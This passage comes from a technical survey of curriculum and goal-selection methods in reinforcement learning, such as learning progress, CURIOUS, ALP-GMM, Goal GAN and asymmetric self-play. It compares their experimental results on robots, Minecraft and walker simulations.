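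Forestier and colleagues tested this with agents that each practised only the magnetic toy, the cart or the ball. The median run covered none of the positions for any of the three. On the physical robot, practising only the ball was worse than moving at random for several objects. For example, the robot covered 3.3% of the left joystick's positions, against 4.7% with random movements. An engineer who wanted one advanced skill would have done better to let the agent practise everything else too. Training only on the target also failed in the game Craftax in 2026.

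AMB avoids this trap without knowing which object leads to which. Until the toy moves, progress on it is zero, and the agent practises it only in its uniform draws. Once the toy moves by accident, the agent has outcomes to compare, and progress can start to rise.

### How much choosing by progress adds

Forestier and colleagues compared AMB and RMB with four other methods. The first was a hand-made curriculum, in which engineers listed the useful objects from easiest to hardest, left out the distractors, and gave each object a fixed share of the run. The second was a flat version, in which a single goal specified the state of every object at once. In the third, the robot practised only the target, and in the fourth, it moved at random.

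The table gives the median run for each method. The experimenters divided the space into small cells, and most figures are the percentage of cells into which the agent moved an object. For the blocks, the figures are percentages of the 32 possible combinations of broken and intact blocks, so 3% means every block stayed intact. For the cart, they are counts of different outcomes.

| | AMB (progress) | RMB (random object) | Hand-made curriculum | Target only | One flat goal space | Random movements |
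|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet stick | 61 | 36 | 67 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Magnetic toy | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minecraft pickaxe | 45 | 35 | 51 | 7 | 15 | 6 |
| Minecraft blocks | 84 | 77 | 100 | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| Minecraft cart | 360 | 162 | 787 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot, right joystick | 18 | 11 | 17 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Robot, ball | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot, sound | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

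Runs of the same method varied a lot. With AMB, the middle half of the runs covered between 0% and 16% of the magnetic toy's positions, and the best run covered about 60%. Agents that discovered the toy early had time to explore it well.

AMB explored more than RMB in all three environments. The difference was significant for every object in Minecraft and, on the physical robot, for both joysticks, the ball, the light and the sound. Some of these differences were small. For the ball, AMB scored 1.1% and RMB 1.0%.

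But random choice of object is a strong method, and it beat every other method that used neither progress nor a curriculum. With it, the agent reached the blocks and the cart in Minecraft, and the robot discovered light and sound. In the preprint, Forestier and colleagues described the results of random and progress-based choice as similar after three runs of each, with 5,000 movements per run. The 2022 comparison used 16 runs of random choice (RMB) and 23 of progress-based choice (AMB), each four times as long, so it could detect a smaller difference.

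Much of AMB's advantage probably comes from ignoring distractors. Forestier and colleagues repeated the stick experiment without the ten distractors, which the agent could not control, using 100 runs of each method. RMB then explored about as well as AMB. With the distractors present, RMB explored less well, while AMB hardly changed. Much of this difference comes from how many goals each method sets for the distractors. RMB sets two thirds of its goals for them, whereas AMB's uniform draws send about 13% of its goals there and its progress-based draws add few more.

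In that environment, the order of practice made little difference as long as the agent could control everything it practised. A simpler rule that only screened out uncontrollable objects might have done as well as learning progress, but Forestier and colleagues did not try one. They also did not repeat the test without distractors in Minecraft or on the robot, where the agent can control a larger share of the objects and random choice wastes less practice.

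An agent that has explored many outcomes may also still fail to produce a particular one on request. After the agents had trained in Minecraft, Forestier and colleagues gave them 800 goals for the pickaxe and 1,000 for the cart. The median AMB agent reached 45% of the pickaxe goals, against 40% for RMB, a significant difference. For cart goals the medians were 11% and 9%, and the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.09). They suggest that randomness in the environment may be the reason. AMB agents had moved the cart in more ways than RMB agents, but there is only weak evidence that they were better at moving it to a requested position.

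The hand-made curriculum gave higher medians than AMB for every object in Minecraft, although it was not significantly better on the goals set after training. On the physical robot, AMB explored more of the right joystick's positions and more sounds than the curriculum did. An engineer writing such a curriculum must already know which object leads to which. The curriculum also moves on after a fixed time, whether or not the agent is ready. In the preprint, some robots following the curriculum never found the next object during the stage meant to lead to it, and then explored all the later ones badly. AMB came close to the curriculum without this knowledge, which is a better argument for learning progress than its lead over random choice.

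The flat goal space did badly partly because many of its goals are impossible, such as moving one toy left and another right in the same movement. But the flat agents also added random noise to the whole movement, whereas AMB preserved the grasp. When Forestier and colleagues removed only the grasp-preserving step from AMB, its coverage of the magnet stick fell from 62% to 13%, close to the flat agents' 11%. The arm moved the stick in only 7% of the trials meant to explore it, down from 95%, and the share for the toy fell from 53% to 0.9%. The way the agent varied its movements therefore mattered more in this environment than whether it chose objects by progress. The effects of the goal space and the noise are hard to separate completely, since the agent can only preserve a grasp if its goal concerns a particular object.

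AMB also isn't a pure test of learning progress, because the agent uses progress only to choose an object, then picks a goal at random from that object's goal space. As with random goal babbling on the simulated arm, random goals mostly lead the agent to vary its most extreme outcomes. Forestier and colleagues point out that this resembles novelty search, an evolutionary method that keeps the most unusual behaviours and varies them.

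### How interest moves between objects

The running averages of progress show when the agent practised with each object. In the stick environment, it started with the hand because it could move nothing else at first. Progress on the sticks rose once the arm had picked one up, and progress on the toys followed in the runs where the agent discovered them. Progress on the black squares stayed at exactly zero. Progress on the cat and the dog stayed low but not at zero, since they wander at random and sometimes end up closer to the target by luck.

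The Minecraft agents practised their own position first, then the shovel and the pickaxe, then the blocks and finally the cart. The timing varied between runs. Forestier and colleagues plotted the progress of two agents, one of which discovered the cart after about 14,000 episodes and the other after about 26,000. The agents also practised with the shovel, which was useless, because learning progress rewards control over an object whether or not that control helps with anything else. They had no reason to prefer the pickaxe until they had broken a block with it.

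On the physical robot, the sequence usually ran from the hand to the left joystick, the right joystick, the toy robot and the ball. Some robots went on to discover the light and the sound. But progress on the hand stayed high until the end of the run, unlike in the two simulations. Forestier and colleagues attribute this to encoding the goals as whole paths, which they did because a joystick springs back after each movement and its final position doesn't show how it moved. There are far more paths than end points, and a hand can follow many of them, so the robot could keep improving. When they switched the stick environment from end points to paths, interest also took longer to fade there.

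How long an agent keeps practising with an object depends on how much there is to learn about it. In these experiments, that depended partly on the engineers' choice of goal space. Changing the encoding prolonged the agent's interest in the hand without any change to its motivation.

The agent can also keep using an earlier skill as part of a later one. When it practises toy goals, it starts from stored movements that include grasping the stick, and AMB preserves the grasp. The agent therefore repeats the grasp thousands of times after it has stopped practising stick goals.

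### What engineers still had to supply

Forestier and colleagues acknowledge that their agents relied on a ready-made object-tracking system and hand-designed goal spaces. AMB also ignores the starting situation when it chooses a goal. This is harmless if nearly everything is possible in every trial, but in a less regular environment the agent might try to move a toy that isn't there.

Other researchers have used the design outside robotics. According to Forestier and colleagues, one group used it to discover new behaviours in self-propelled oil droplets, varying the chemical recipe instead of the arm movement. *Complex System Exploration with Interactive Human Guidance* (2025) uses an IMGEP to search for diverse behaviour in complex systems.

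Language models can now do some of the engineers' work. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, have a language model look at a scene, propose play tasks and write robot code to attempt them. Their system chooses the task with the highest product of two scores. One is higher for combinations of objects and skills that the robot has rarely tried. The other is $4\bar r(1-\bar r)$, which peaks when $\bar r$, the average success rate of the skills that the task requires, is one half. The system therefore favours novel tasks of intermediate difficulty, but it does not measure progress.

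After play, Zhang and colleagues' system solved 43.8% of the tasks in LIBERO-PRO, a simulated test of object handling, compared with 23.2% for an earlier system that had not played. Part of this gain may come from the extra agents that plan, check and retry each task. But the skills themselves also helped, since adding them to the earlier system raised its success rate in a different simulator by 8.9 percentage points.

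AMB keeps its past trials in memory, and the stored movements never change. The agent therefore generalises less well than a single network trained on all the data, but practising with the toy cannot erase what it has learned about the stick. This makes it less risky for AMB to use plain learning progress, which gives no extra practice to goals where competence has fallen. In 2019, an agent called CURIOUS combined an early version of this design with a single neural network for all its goals, so it had to cope with forgetting.

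## An agent that returns to skills it is losing: CURIOUS, 2019

CURIOUS is a reinforcement-learning agent that trains one neural network on several kinds of goal. It divides its practice among them according to absolute learning progress (ALP), the size of the recent change in its success rate on each. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2019) tested it on a simulated robot arm.

Colas and colleagues argue that agents built on a memory of past movements, like those of Forestier and colleagues, cope badly when the starting situation varies. A neural network can adjust to it, but can also forget skills it has learned. CURIOUS therefore uses ALP both to find what it can learn next and to detect which skills it is losing.

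### The arm and its modules

The arm has seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. Two cubes start each episode at random places on a table in front of it. At each step the agent sets four numbers, three to move the gripper and one to control how far it opens. The agent observes 40 numbers, plus three for every extra cube in the scene.

Colas and colleagues group the goals into modules. A module is a goal space together with the function that scores the goals in it, so pushing cube 1 is a module and a particular spot on the table is a goal within it. The arm can achieve goals in four modules:

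- Reach: bring the gripper to a point in space.
- Push: bring cube 1 to a point on the table.
- Pick and Place: bring cube 1 to a point in space.
- Stack: put cube 1 on top of cube 2.

The reward is 0 when the gripper or cube is within 0.05 units of its target and −1 otherwise. Stack also requires the gripper to be more than 0.06 units from the target, since the arm could otherwise succeed by holding one cube above the other.

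The distractors are additional Push modules for cubes that are out of reach and move at random.

### One network for every module

The network's input has three parts: the observation, a goal vector with a slot for every module, and a descriptor that identifies the current module with a 1 and has a 0 for each of the others. Suppose there are two modules, one with goals of two coordinates and the other with goals of one. If the agent is aiming for (0.3, 0.7) in the first module, the goal vector is (0.3, 0.7, 0) and the descriptor is (1, 0). Because the unused slot holds a zero, training on this goal doesn't change the weights attached to that slot. The modules share the rest of the network.

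CURIOUS learns with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), which trains two networks, an actor and a critic. The critic estimates how much reward will follow an action, given the state and the goal. It learns by moving this estimate closer to the sum of the current step's reward and its discounted estimate for the next step. The actor is the policy, and it learns to choose actions for which the critic's estimate is high. DDPG is off-policy, which means it can learn from behaviour other than its current policy's, so CURIOUS can reuse an attempt at one module to train another.

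### Choosing what to attempt and what to learn from

The agent spends 10% of its episodes testing itself. In these episodes it picks a module and a target at random, acts without its usual exploratory noise, and records 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. After *n* tests in module $M_i$, what Colas and colleagues call the agent's subjective competence, $C_i(n)$, is its success rate over the latest 300, and its learning progress is $LP_i = C_i(n) - C_i(n-300)$. With *N* modules and ε set to 0.4, the selection rule from the opening section becomes

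$$p(M_i) = \frac{0.4}{N} + 0.6\,\frac{\lvert LP_i\rvert}{\sum_{j}\lvert LP_j\rvert}$$

With four modules, each one therefore has a probability of at least 10% and at most 70%.

Over windows this long, a coin-toss module would have a typical ALP of about 0.03 by chance alone, compared with 0.125 in the earlier example. But with four modules, only one episode in 40 tests any particular module, so it takes about 12,000 episodes to collect 300 results. Early in training, the agent has to use fewer.

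CURIOUS uses the probabilities twice. First, they determine which module the agent attempts next. The agent then draws a target uniformly from that module's goal space. Earlier agents had also chosen what to practise by progress. The second use was new, according to Colas and colleagues: the probabilities also determine which module the network learns about from stored experience. This works as follows:

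1. After an episode, the agent files its steps under every module whose outcome changed. If the arm nudged cube 1 while trying to stack it, the episode counts as experience for Push.
2. For each training batch, the agent draws steps from each module's file according to the probabilities. If these are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, a batch of 100 steps contains 60 for the first module and 20 for each of the others.
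3. The agent replaces the module descriptor stored with each step by that of the module it is training.
4. In 80% of cases, it also replaces the goal with an outcome from later in the same episode, as in ordinary hindsight relabelling.
5. It recalculates the rewards for the new modules and goals, then updates the actor and the critic.

The Flowers team, the group at the French institute Inria where CURIOUS originated, illustrate this with a robot that tries to lift a glass and later learns from the attempt as if it had been trying to push the glass. They add that the agent might even learn a goal it has never attempted.

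The agent's choice of what to attempt affects the experience it gathers, and its choice of what to replay affects which skills the network improves. Colas and colleagues always switched both kinds of choice on or off together, so their experiments cannot separate the effects.

### Comparisons with other designs

Every comparison used ten random seeds per method. At regular intervals, the experimenters froze the policy and tested it on 95 random goals that the arm could achieve. These tests were separate from the agent's own tests and were not used in its training.

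The first experiment compared three ways of representing goals, without using learning progress. There were four achievable modules and four distractors. In the flat version, each goal specified a target for every module at once, and the success rate stayed at zero. The targets conflicted, as they did in the flat goal space that Forestier and colleagues tried. The experiment reveals little about the effect of hindsight relabelling, because all three versions used it.

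The second version trained a separate expert network for each module, and the experts shared their data. It needed about 450,000 episodes to learn the achievable goals, compared with about 250,000 for the single network. Colas and colleagues suggest that the single network learned faster because features learned for one module are useful for others. This explanation is more likely than a difference in the amount of training. Each expert trained in only one of every eight rounds, but the single network also had to divide its training among eight modules.

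The remaining experiments compared CURIOUS with the same single network choosing modules at random for both attempts and replay. One experiment varied the number of distractors. Random choice spends half its practice on distractors when there are four and 64% when there are seven. CURIOUS still samples distractors in its uniform draws, but because it makes no progress on them, they should take only about 20% of the practice it allocates by the formula in the first case and 25% in the second.

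CURIOUS's advantage over choosing modules at random grew as Colas and colleagues increased the number of distractors, cubes that move by themselves and that the agent cannot touch, from zero to four and then seven. Replay may have contributed. Filing only the episodes in which an outcome changed does not exclude the distractors, because their positions change without the agent. An agent that replays modules at random therefore also spends much of its network training on them.

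### The order of learning

Colas and colleagues also plotted a single run of CURIOUS without distractors. The agent mastered Reach within about 10,000 episodes, and its ALP on that task then stayed low. It learned Push next. It made little progress on Pick and Place or Stack until about 35,000 episodes.

In five runs with three distractors, the agent always learned Reach first and Push second, but it learned the other two modules in either order or at the same time. Colas and colleagues attribute this variation to early luck. A few chance successes in Stack raise its ALP, so the agent practises it more and succeeds more often. Two agents with the same algorithm and arm can therefore practise different modules for a while. Some of the ordering comes from the difficulty of the tasks, since an agent choosing at random would probably also learn the easier modules first.

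### What happens when a skill slips

The single run also contains an example of forgetting. The agent had learned Pick and Place when its success rate there fell, at around 75,000 to 80,000 episodes. Nothing in the environment had changed. The run followed the same pattern as goal D in the opening example:

1. Competence fell, probably because training on the other modules had overwritten part of the skill.
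2. ALP rose as failures built up in the agent's self-tests.
3. Practice resumed. The module's probability went up, so the agent attempted Pick and Place more often and also trained on more stored steps relabelled for it.

According to the Flowers team, the renewed practice limited the drop. A recovery also counts as a change in competence, so the agent is likely to keep practising the module while relearning it.

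The choice rule may contribute to the forgetting. Once the agent has mastered a module, ALP for that module approaches zero and the agent rarely practises it, which is when a shared network is most likely to lose the skill. The Flowers team mention this risk and say that ALP only partly offsets it. Over a long run, CURIOUS might therefore neglect a skill, lose some of it and return to it several times.

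Using the absolute value also assumes that a recent decline is evidence that more training may help, as Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) point out in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*. This is plausible if the network has overwritten a skill that it can relearn. But if a cube had rolled permanently out of reach, competence would fall in the same way, and the agent would practise an impossible task until both windows contained only failures.

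The agent can also make the reverse error and overlook a skill it has lost. ALP measures change in competence, not its level, so if a skill collapsed and stayed at zero long enough to fill both windows, its ALP would also be zero. The agent could not then distinguish the lost skill from one it had never been able to learn, and with four modules it would choose that module only 10% of the time. ALP works best if the agent responds while competence is still falling.

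We cannot tell from one run whether ALP caused the recovery, because there is no matching run in which the agent ignored the loss. Colas and colleagues could not trigger forgetting on demand, so they caused a loss of skill in another way.

### The shifted sensor

This experiment used four modules: Reach, Push with cube 1, Pick and Place with cube 1, and Push with cube 2. After 237,500 episodes, the experimenters shifted the agent's reading of cube 2's position by 0.05 units, about the width of a cube, and left it shifted for the rest of the run. The agent could no longer push cube 2 successfully, and its average success rate over the four modules dropped by about a quarter.

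CURIOUS regained 95% of its earlier average in 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for random choice. Colas and colleagues call this 45% faster, meaning that it took 45% fewer episodes (*p* < 0.0001 over ten runs of each method). Since the average covers four modules, an agent could reach 95% before fully relearning the damaged one. If success was nearly perfect before the shift and the other three modules were unaffected, the agent needed to succeed at only about 80% of its goals for cube 2 to reach that mark.

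The formula lets CURIOUS give one module up to 70% of its practice, nearly three times the 25% the module would get under random choice. The saving in time was smaller than that ratio might suggest, probably in part because the self-tests take time to show the fall. Replaying stored experience may also help less than it does after ordinary forgetting, because the sensor still read correctly when that experience was recorded.

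The random agent recovered too, because it never stopped practising any module. The experiment therefore shows that choosing modules by ALP shortens the recovery, but not that recovery depends on it. It also doesn't show whether taking the absolute value matters, because Colas and colleagues did not test an agent that used plain learning progress. They also did not test a rule that favours goals of intermediate difficulty, which might return to a skill that had slipped from 95% to 60%.

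### Reviewing a skill before it slips

Research on language models suggests that waiting for a measurable loss has a drawback. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The standard algorithm samples several answers to each problem and learns from the differences between them. If the model always solves a problem, there are no such differences to learn from, but updates from other problems can still make the model worse at it. Of 1,275 reviews of problems the model had mastered, 269 (21%) produced a mixture of right and wrong answers.

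ReMind, a method by Qin and colleagues, puts some mastered problems in a queue and retests the model on them at regular intervals. Problems the model still solves every time leave the queue, and the rest go to the back for another review. These reviews make up only about 2% of the training problems but raised the average score on eight image-and-text benchmarks from 60.25 to 64.06. The researchers also delayed the review of the same problems by 5, 10, 20 or 40 training steps, and the gap in retention between delayed and immediate review grew with the delay.

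CURIOUS has no review schedule of this kind, although its random choices and self-tests partly serve the same purpose. Its extra practice begins only after competence has fallen far enough to affect the average over a long window. The result for language models suggests that CURIOUS might retain more if it reviewed mastered modules sooner, but nobody has shown that this result carries over to a robot arm. *Replay on Demand* (2026) describes a method closer to ALP for the continued pretraining of language models. The method adjusts how much old material to repeat, and which material, according to what the model is currently forgetting.

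### Persistence on a list supplied by engineers

CURIOUS is evidence of one kind of persistence across practice, returning to a goal. The agent mostly stopped practising a skill, then resumed after its own tests showed a loss, without instruction from the experimenters. But the Pick and Place module could not disappear from the agent's options, because engineers had supplied the modules, their goal spaces and their scoring functions, and random choices guaranteed each module a share of the practice. The experiments do not show whether an agent would keep or return to goals it had invented itself.

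The agent can also persist for a less useful reason. Colas and colleagues note that its estimate of progress lags behind the true value, so it keeps practising modules it has already mastered and is slow to respond to modules that have just become learnable. It is acting on old test results, though an observer who saw only its choices might mistake this for commitment.

In a later survey, Colas and colleagues describe a 2021 variant that multiplies ALP by one minus the success rate, so that the agent favours skills that are changing and still weak. This would reduce practice on nearly mastered skills, but it would also weaken the response to early forgetting. Suppose one skill falls from 95% to 85% while another rises from 10% to 20%. Both have an ALP of 0.10, but their weights, based on the latest success rates, are 0.015 and 0.08. The agent would practise the improving skill more than five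 times as much as the slipping one.

Quick tests suggested that CURIOUS could handle at least ten achievable modules, but Colas and colleagues expected it to fail with many more. They proposed splitting the modules among several networks, which would also limit forgetting. Later work used progress to choose among many more goals. *MAGELLAN* (2025), for example, learned to predict progress on goals stated in language, without expert-defined categories.

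CURIOUS also picks targets within a module at random. Every spot on the table is equally likely to be the next Push goal, even if the arm always succeeds near its base and improves only near the edge of its reach. Colas and colleagues suggested using SAGG-RIAC to divide each module's goal space into regions, which would let the agent use learning progress to choose targets as well as modules.

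## Choosing among continuous tasks: ALP-GMM and its rivals

CURIOUS tracked progress on a few modules, each with its own record of test results. But many tasks vary continuously. An obstacle track, for example, can have hurdles of any height and spacing, so a learner rarely meets the same track twice. ALP-GMM estimates absolute learning progress (ALP) across a continuous space of tasks and picks tasks mostly from the areas where ALP is highest. *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments* (Portelas, Colas and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a teacher, a program that chooses tasks for a separate learning agent, the student. The teacher uses only the parameters of each task and the reward the student earned on it, and has no access to the student's internal state.

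SAGG-RIAC splits a continuous space into rectangular regions. ALP-GMM uses a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), which describes points as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters. The clusters can be stretched or tilted, so they can follow diagonal boundaries.

### How ALP-GMM picks a task

1. Start at random. The teacher draws 250 tasks uniformly from the whole space.
2. Score each task. After every episode, the teacher finds the most similar task in its entire history and takes the difference between the two rewards, $ALP = \lvert r_{new} - r_{old} \rvert$.
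3. Fit the clusters. The teacher takes the latest 250 tasks, adds each task's ALP as an extra coordinate, and fits several mixtures with between 2 and 10 Gaussians.
4. Keep one mixture. The teacher keeps the one with the lowest Akaike information criterion, $2k - 2\ln L$, where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters and *L* is the likelihood of the data under the mixture.
5. Draw the next 250 tasks. In 80% of cases, the teacher picks a Gaussian with probability proportional to its mean ALP and draws a task from it. In the other 20%, it draws a task uniformly from the whole space. Then it returns to step 3, scoring each new task as in step 2.

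The Akaike criterion prevents the teacher from always using ten clusters. If tasks have two parameters and each Gaussian can take any shape, an extra Gaussian adds ten adjustable numbers, so the criterion favours it only if it raises $\ln L$ by more than 10. The last step is a bandit algorithm like the one Forestier and colleagues used to choose among objects, except that it chooses among clusters, which the teacher refits during training.

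The numbers in this example are invented. The student earns a reward of 180 on a track whose hurdles are 1.2 high and 3.0 apart. The most similar earlier track had hurdles 1.1 high and 3.1 apart, and the student earned 60 on it. The ALP is therefore 120, and the teacher stores the point (1.2, 3.0, 120). At the next fit, the best mixture has three Gaussians with mean ALPs of 90, 45 and 15, and the new point falls in the first. The means add up to 150, so the teacher draws 0.8 × 90/150 = 48% of the next tasks from the first Gaussian, 24% from the second and 8% from the third. It draws the remaining 20% from anywhere in the task space.

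Searching the whole history lets the teacher detect forgetting that happened long ago. Suppose the student once earned 280 on low hurdles, has not practised them for thousands of episodes, and now falls over and earns −50. A single random draw in that area produces an ALP of 330. CURIOUS would miss the forgetting if both of its recent test windows contained only results from after it happened. But ALP-GMM's signal also fades, because each failure joins the history and may be the nearest neighbour of the next attempt. The teacher then compares two failures and measures no change.

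### Walkers on obstacle tracks

Portelas and colleagues tested the method on BipedalWalker, a two-dimensional simulation in which a walker has to cross a track without falling. The student learned with Soft Actor-Critic, an off-policy algorithm with an actor and a critic, like CURIOUS's DDPG. It earned reward for moving forward, received a small penalty for using its motors and lost 100 points if its head hit an obstacle. The tracks, called Stump Tracks, varied in the height and spacing of their stumps. After 20 million steps, they counted how many of 50 test tracks the student had mastered, which meant earning more than 230 points. They ran each teacher 32 times.

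ALP-GMM had four competitors: random choice, RIAC, a hand-made curriculum that moved from easy to hard tracks, and an earlier mixture method called Covar-GMM. Covar-GMM favours clusters in which reward has risen over the latest window. It ignores falls in reward and anything older than the window.

With the standard walker, ALP-GMM's students mastered 39.6% of the test tracks on average, compared with 33.3% for Covar-GMM, 32.1% for RIAC and 18.2% for random choice. The hand-made curriculum led for the first 10 million steps, then fell to about RIAC's level. It had moved on to tracks the student could not master and stayed there, so the student forgot the easier ones.

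The results depended on how much of the space the student could manage. Halving the length of the walker's legs made most tracks impossible. The hand-made curriculum then did best, with more than 20% of tracks mastered, because its designers knew where the easy tracks were. ALP-GMM reached 14.9%, and 13 of its 32 students mastered none. A larger, four-legged walker mastered nearly all the tracks even when they were chosen at random. Choosing by progress therefore helped most when much of the space was impossible but the teacher could still find tracks on which the student could begin to learn.

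Portelas and colleagues also tried a harder set of tracks with 12 parameters, two of which changed only the colour of the obstacles. After 80 million steps, the four-legged student had mastered 80% of the test tracks with ALP-GMM and 68% with the hand-made curriculum. With random choice, 16 of 25 students could not complete any test tracks at the end, although all of them had mastered some earlier. None of the students trained with ALP-GMM ended this way.

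Comparing ALP-GMM with Covar-GMM gives some evidence on whether using the absolute value helps, which the CURIOUS experiments never tested separately. ALP-GMM did significantly better with the standard walker and on the 12-parameter tracks, but it also has a longer memory, which may explain part of its advantage. Portelas and colleagues also ran artificial tests in which a simple formula replaced the student and practice could only raise the reward. Covar-GMM was slightly better in most of these, which makes sense because tracking declines doesn't help when the student cannot forget.

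### When the teacher counts as part of the agent

The walker's goal is always to move forward. It does not choose that goal, and the simulation supplies the score. Portelas and colleagues distinguish between goals, which change what earns reward, and environments, which change the world the agent acts in. In these experiments, ALP-GMM chose environments.

Whether ALP-GMM sets its own goals depends, as with Agent57, on what one counts as the agent. If the teacher and student count as one system, that system chooses what to practise but not what counts as success. It would set its own goals if the parameters described outcomes (such as places to reach), the student's policy took them as input, and the system scored its own attempts. None of this would require changing ALP-GMM's formulas. Portelas and colleagues suggest running a separate copy of it in each goal space that an agent discovers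 for itself.

### Choosing goals by their difficulty

Other teachers ignore whether the student is improving and ask only how hard a goal currently is. Goal GAN, the method of Florensa and colleagues, trains the student on goals of intermediate difficulty:

$$GOID = \{\, g : R_{min} \le R^g(\pi) \le R_{max} \,\}$$

Here $R^g(\pi)$ is the probability that the current policy π reaches goal *g*. Florensa and colleagues set the limits at 0.1 and 0.9. Below 0.1, the student succeeds too rarely to learn much, and above 0.9, it has little left to learn. They found that the exact values hardly mattered as long as the lower limit stayed under 0.25 and the upper one above 0.75.

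Goal GAN finds new goals in this range with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The teacher first labels each goal from the last round as suitable if the student's success rate on it fell within the limits. The discriminator learns to tell suitable goals from unsuitable ones and from invented ones. The generator learns to invent goals that the discriminator classes as suitable. A third of the practice goals come from a store of earlier ones, so that the student does not forget how to reach them. The generator starts from places the untrained student reaches by accident, since random goals would mostly be too hard.

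When a four-legged robot learned to walk through a U-shaped maze, only about 20% of the goals were of intermediate difficulty at any time. It learned almost as fast as a robot whose goals were all of intermediate difficulty, which the experimenters arranged by testing a huge number of candidates and discarding the unsuitable ones. In a maze with several branches, a simple moving point succeeded at 1.4% of all reachable goals in the first round, 53% in the tenth and 98% in the hundredth.

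Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Automated curricula through setter-solver interactions*, deliberately asked for goals of every difficulty. Their system has a solver (the student), a setter that generates goals, and a judge that predicts how likely the solver is to reach each one. The setter receives a random number *z* and a requested success rate *f*, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and produces a goal $S(z,f)$. Training reduces three losses:

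- The validity loss makes the setter more likely to produce goals that the solver has reached, including by accident. This is hindsight relabelling applied to the choice of goals.
- The feasibility loss is $(J(S(z,f)) - \ln\frac{f}{1-f})^2$, where *J* is the judge's prediction expressed as log odds. If the request is for 20% success and the judge predicts 50%, the loss is $(0 + 1.39)^2$, or about 1.9.
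- The coverage loss rewards variety, so that the setter does not answer every request with the same few goals.

Unlike ALP-GMM, the setter can also observe the starting scene when it chooses a task. This matters when the possible goals change between episodes, as in a test where the solver had to bring a certain colour into view in a room that the experimenters had recoloured.

Racanière and colleagues object to following progress because dividing a large task space into regions and tracking each one can take too much computation. This objection applies more to SAGG-RIAC than to ALP-GMM, which needs only one stored neighbour for each new task. They also point out that a difficult goal can be useless, such as teaching a self-driving car to do flips. Choosing goals by progress has the same problem, since a car could improve rapidly at flips. To address this, they add an optional fourth loss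 that moves the generated goals towards ones that people want.

Asymmetric self-play needs neither a list of goals nor a success threshold. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, gave one agent two policies, called Alice and Bob. Alice acts for a while and then stops. Bob must either return the world to its starting state or, after a reset, reach the state where Alice stopped. Their rewards are

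$$R_B = -\gamma\, t_B, \qquad R_A = \gamma \max(0,\; t_B - t_A)$$

where $t_A$ and $t_B$ are the numbers of steps each takes and γ sets the scale. If Bob fails, $t_B$ is all the time left in the episode.

Suppose γ = 0.01 and the limit is 80 steps. If Alice takes 10 steps and Bob takes 25, Alice's reward is 0.15 and Bob's is −0.25. If Bob fails at the same task, $t_B$ is 70 and Alice's reward is 0.60. But if Alice takes 30 steps on a task that Bob fails, Alice's reward is only 0.20. Alice therefore gets the most reward from the shortest tasks that Bob cannot do.

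Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that in a finite, predictable world, Bob should end up taking the shortest route between any two states. At equilibrium, neither policy can earn more reward while the other stays the same. Alice must then be earning no reward, because any reward would mean Bob was slower than necessary on a task Alice set, and Bob could do better by speeding up. Bob also can't be slow on a task Alice never sets, because Alice could then earn reward by taking the fast route and setting that task.

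They tested this in a corridor with 25 positions. When Alice moved at random, Bob learned quickly at first but never practised long journeys, which limited its later performance. When Alice learned too, Bob eventually did as well as an agent with a bonus for rarely visited positions. However, Florensa and colleagues found that training Alice took as many attempts as training Bob, and that Goal GAN learned faster even when Alice's attempts were not counted. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (2024) describes a later variant that lets Bob learn from Alice's movements after a failed attempt.

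### Where difficulty and progress part

Colas and colleagues describe intermediate difficulty as a proxy for improvement: agents are likely to improve at goals that they sometimes reach. A common model of learning shows when the proxy works. If the success rate *p* follows an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of attempts *n* grows, then

$$\frac{dp}{dn} = k\,p\,(1-p)$$

where *k* is how quickly the agent learns the task. Progress is fastest at a success rate of one half. If *k* is the same for every task, both signals rank the tasks in the same order.

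The signals diverge when some tasks are more learnable than others. For the coin toss in the opening section, for example, *k* is zero. Portelas and colleagues criticise Goal GAN because it can keep choosing goals on which competence has stalled between the two limits.

ALP-GMM has a similar weakness, however, because it compares single episodes. Suppose each attempt either succeeds or fails, and the success rate was $p_1$ at the time of the earlier attempt and is $p_2$ now. The average ALP is the probability that the two results differ:

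$$p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)$$

For a task that never changes, this is $2p(1-p)$, which is a measure of difficulty. The table applies the formula to five invented tasks.

| Task | Earlier success rate | Current success rate | Within Goal GAN's limits | ALP from long windows | Average ALP from single episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | 0.30 | 0.55 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Calling a coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes | 0 | 0.50 |
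| Stuck on a plateau | 0.80 | 0.80 | Yes | 0 | 0.32 |
| First successes | 0 | 0.08 | No | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Mastered, starting to slip | 1.00 | 0.92 | No | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Very long windows separate the improving task from the coin toss, but single episodes hardly distinguish them. Averaging over a whole cluster of tasks does not help, because ALP-GMM takes the absolute value before it averages. It would have to average several rewards before subtracting, which would take more episodes. In BipedalWalker, the reward can take intermediate values, so the formula does not apply exactly, but luck still affects the result because the simulation randomly varies the height of each stump. Portelas and colleagues did not test a task that depended on chance alone.

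Chance is a problem for self-play too. If opening a door takes luck, Alice can stop whenever it happens to open and leave Bob to open it again. Alice may keep earning reward from a task that Bob cannot improve at. The equilibrium argument does not rule this out because it assumes a predictable world.

In the last two rows of the table, progress is the better signal. Measuring progress over a long window can reveal a skill that is just emerging or starting to slip, while Goal GAN does not respond to either change until the success rate crosses one of its limits.

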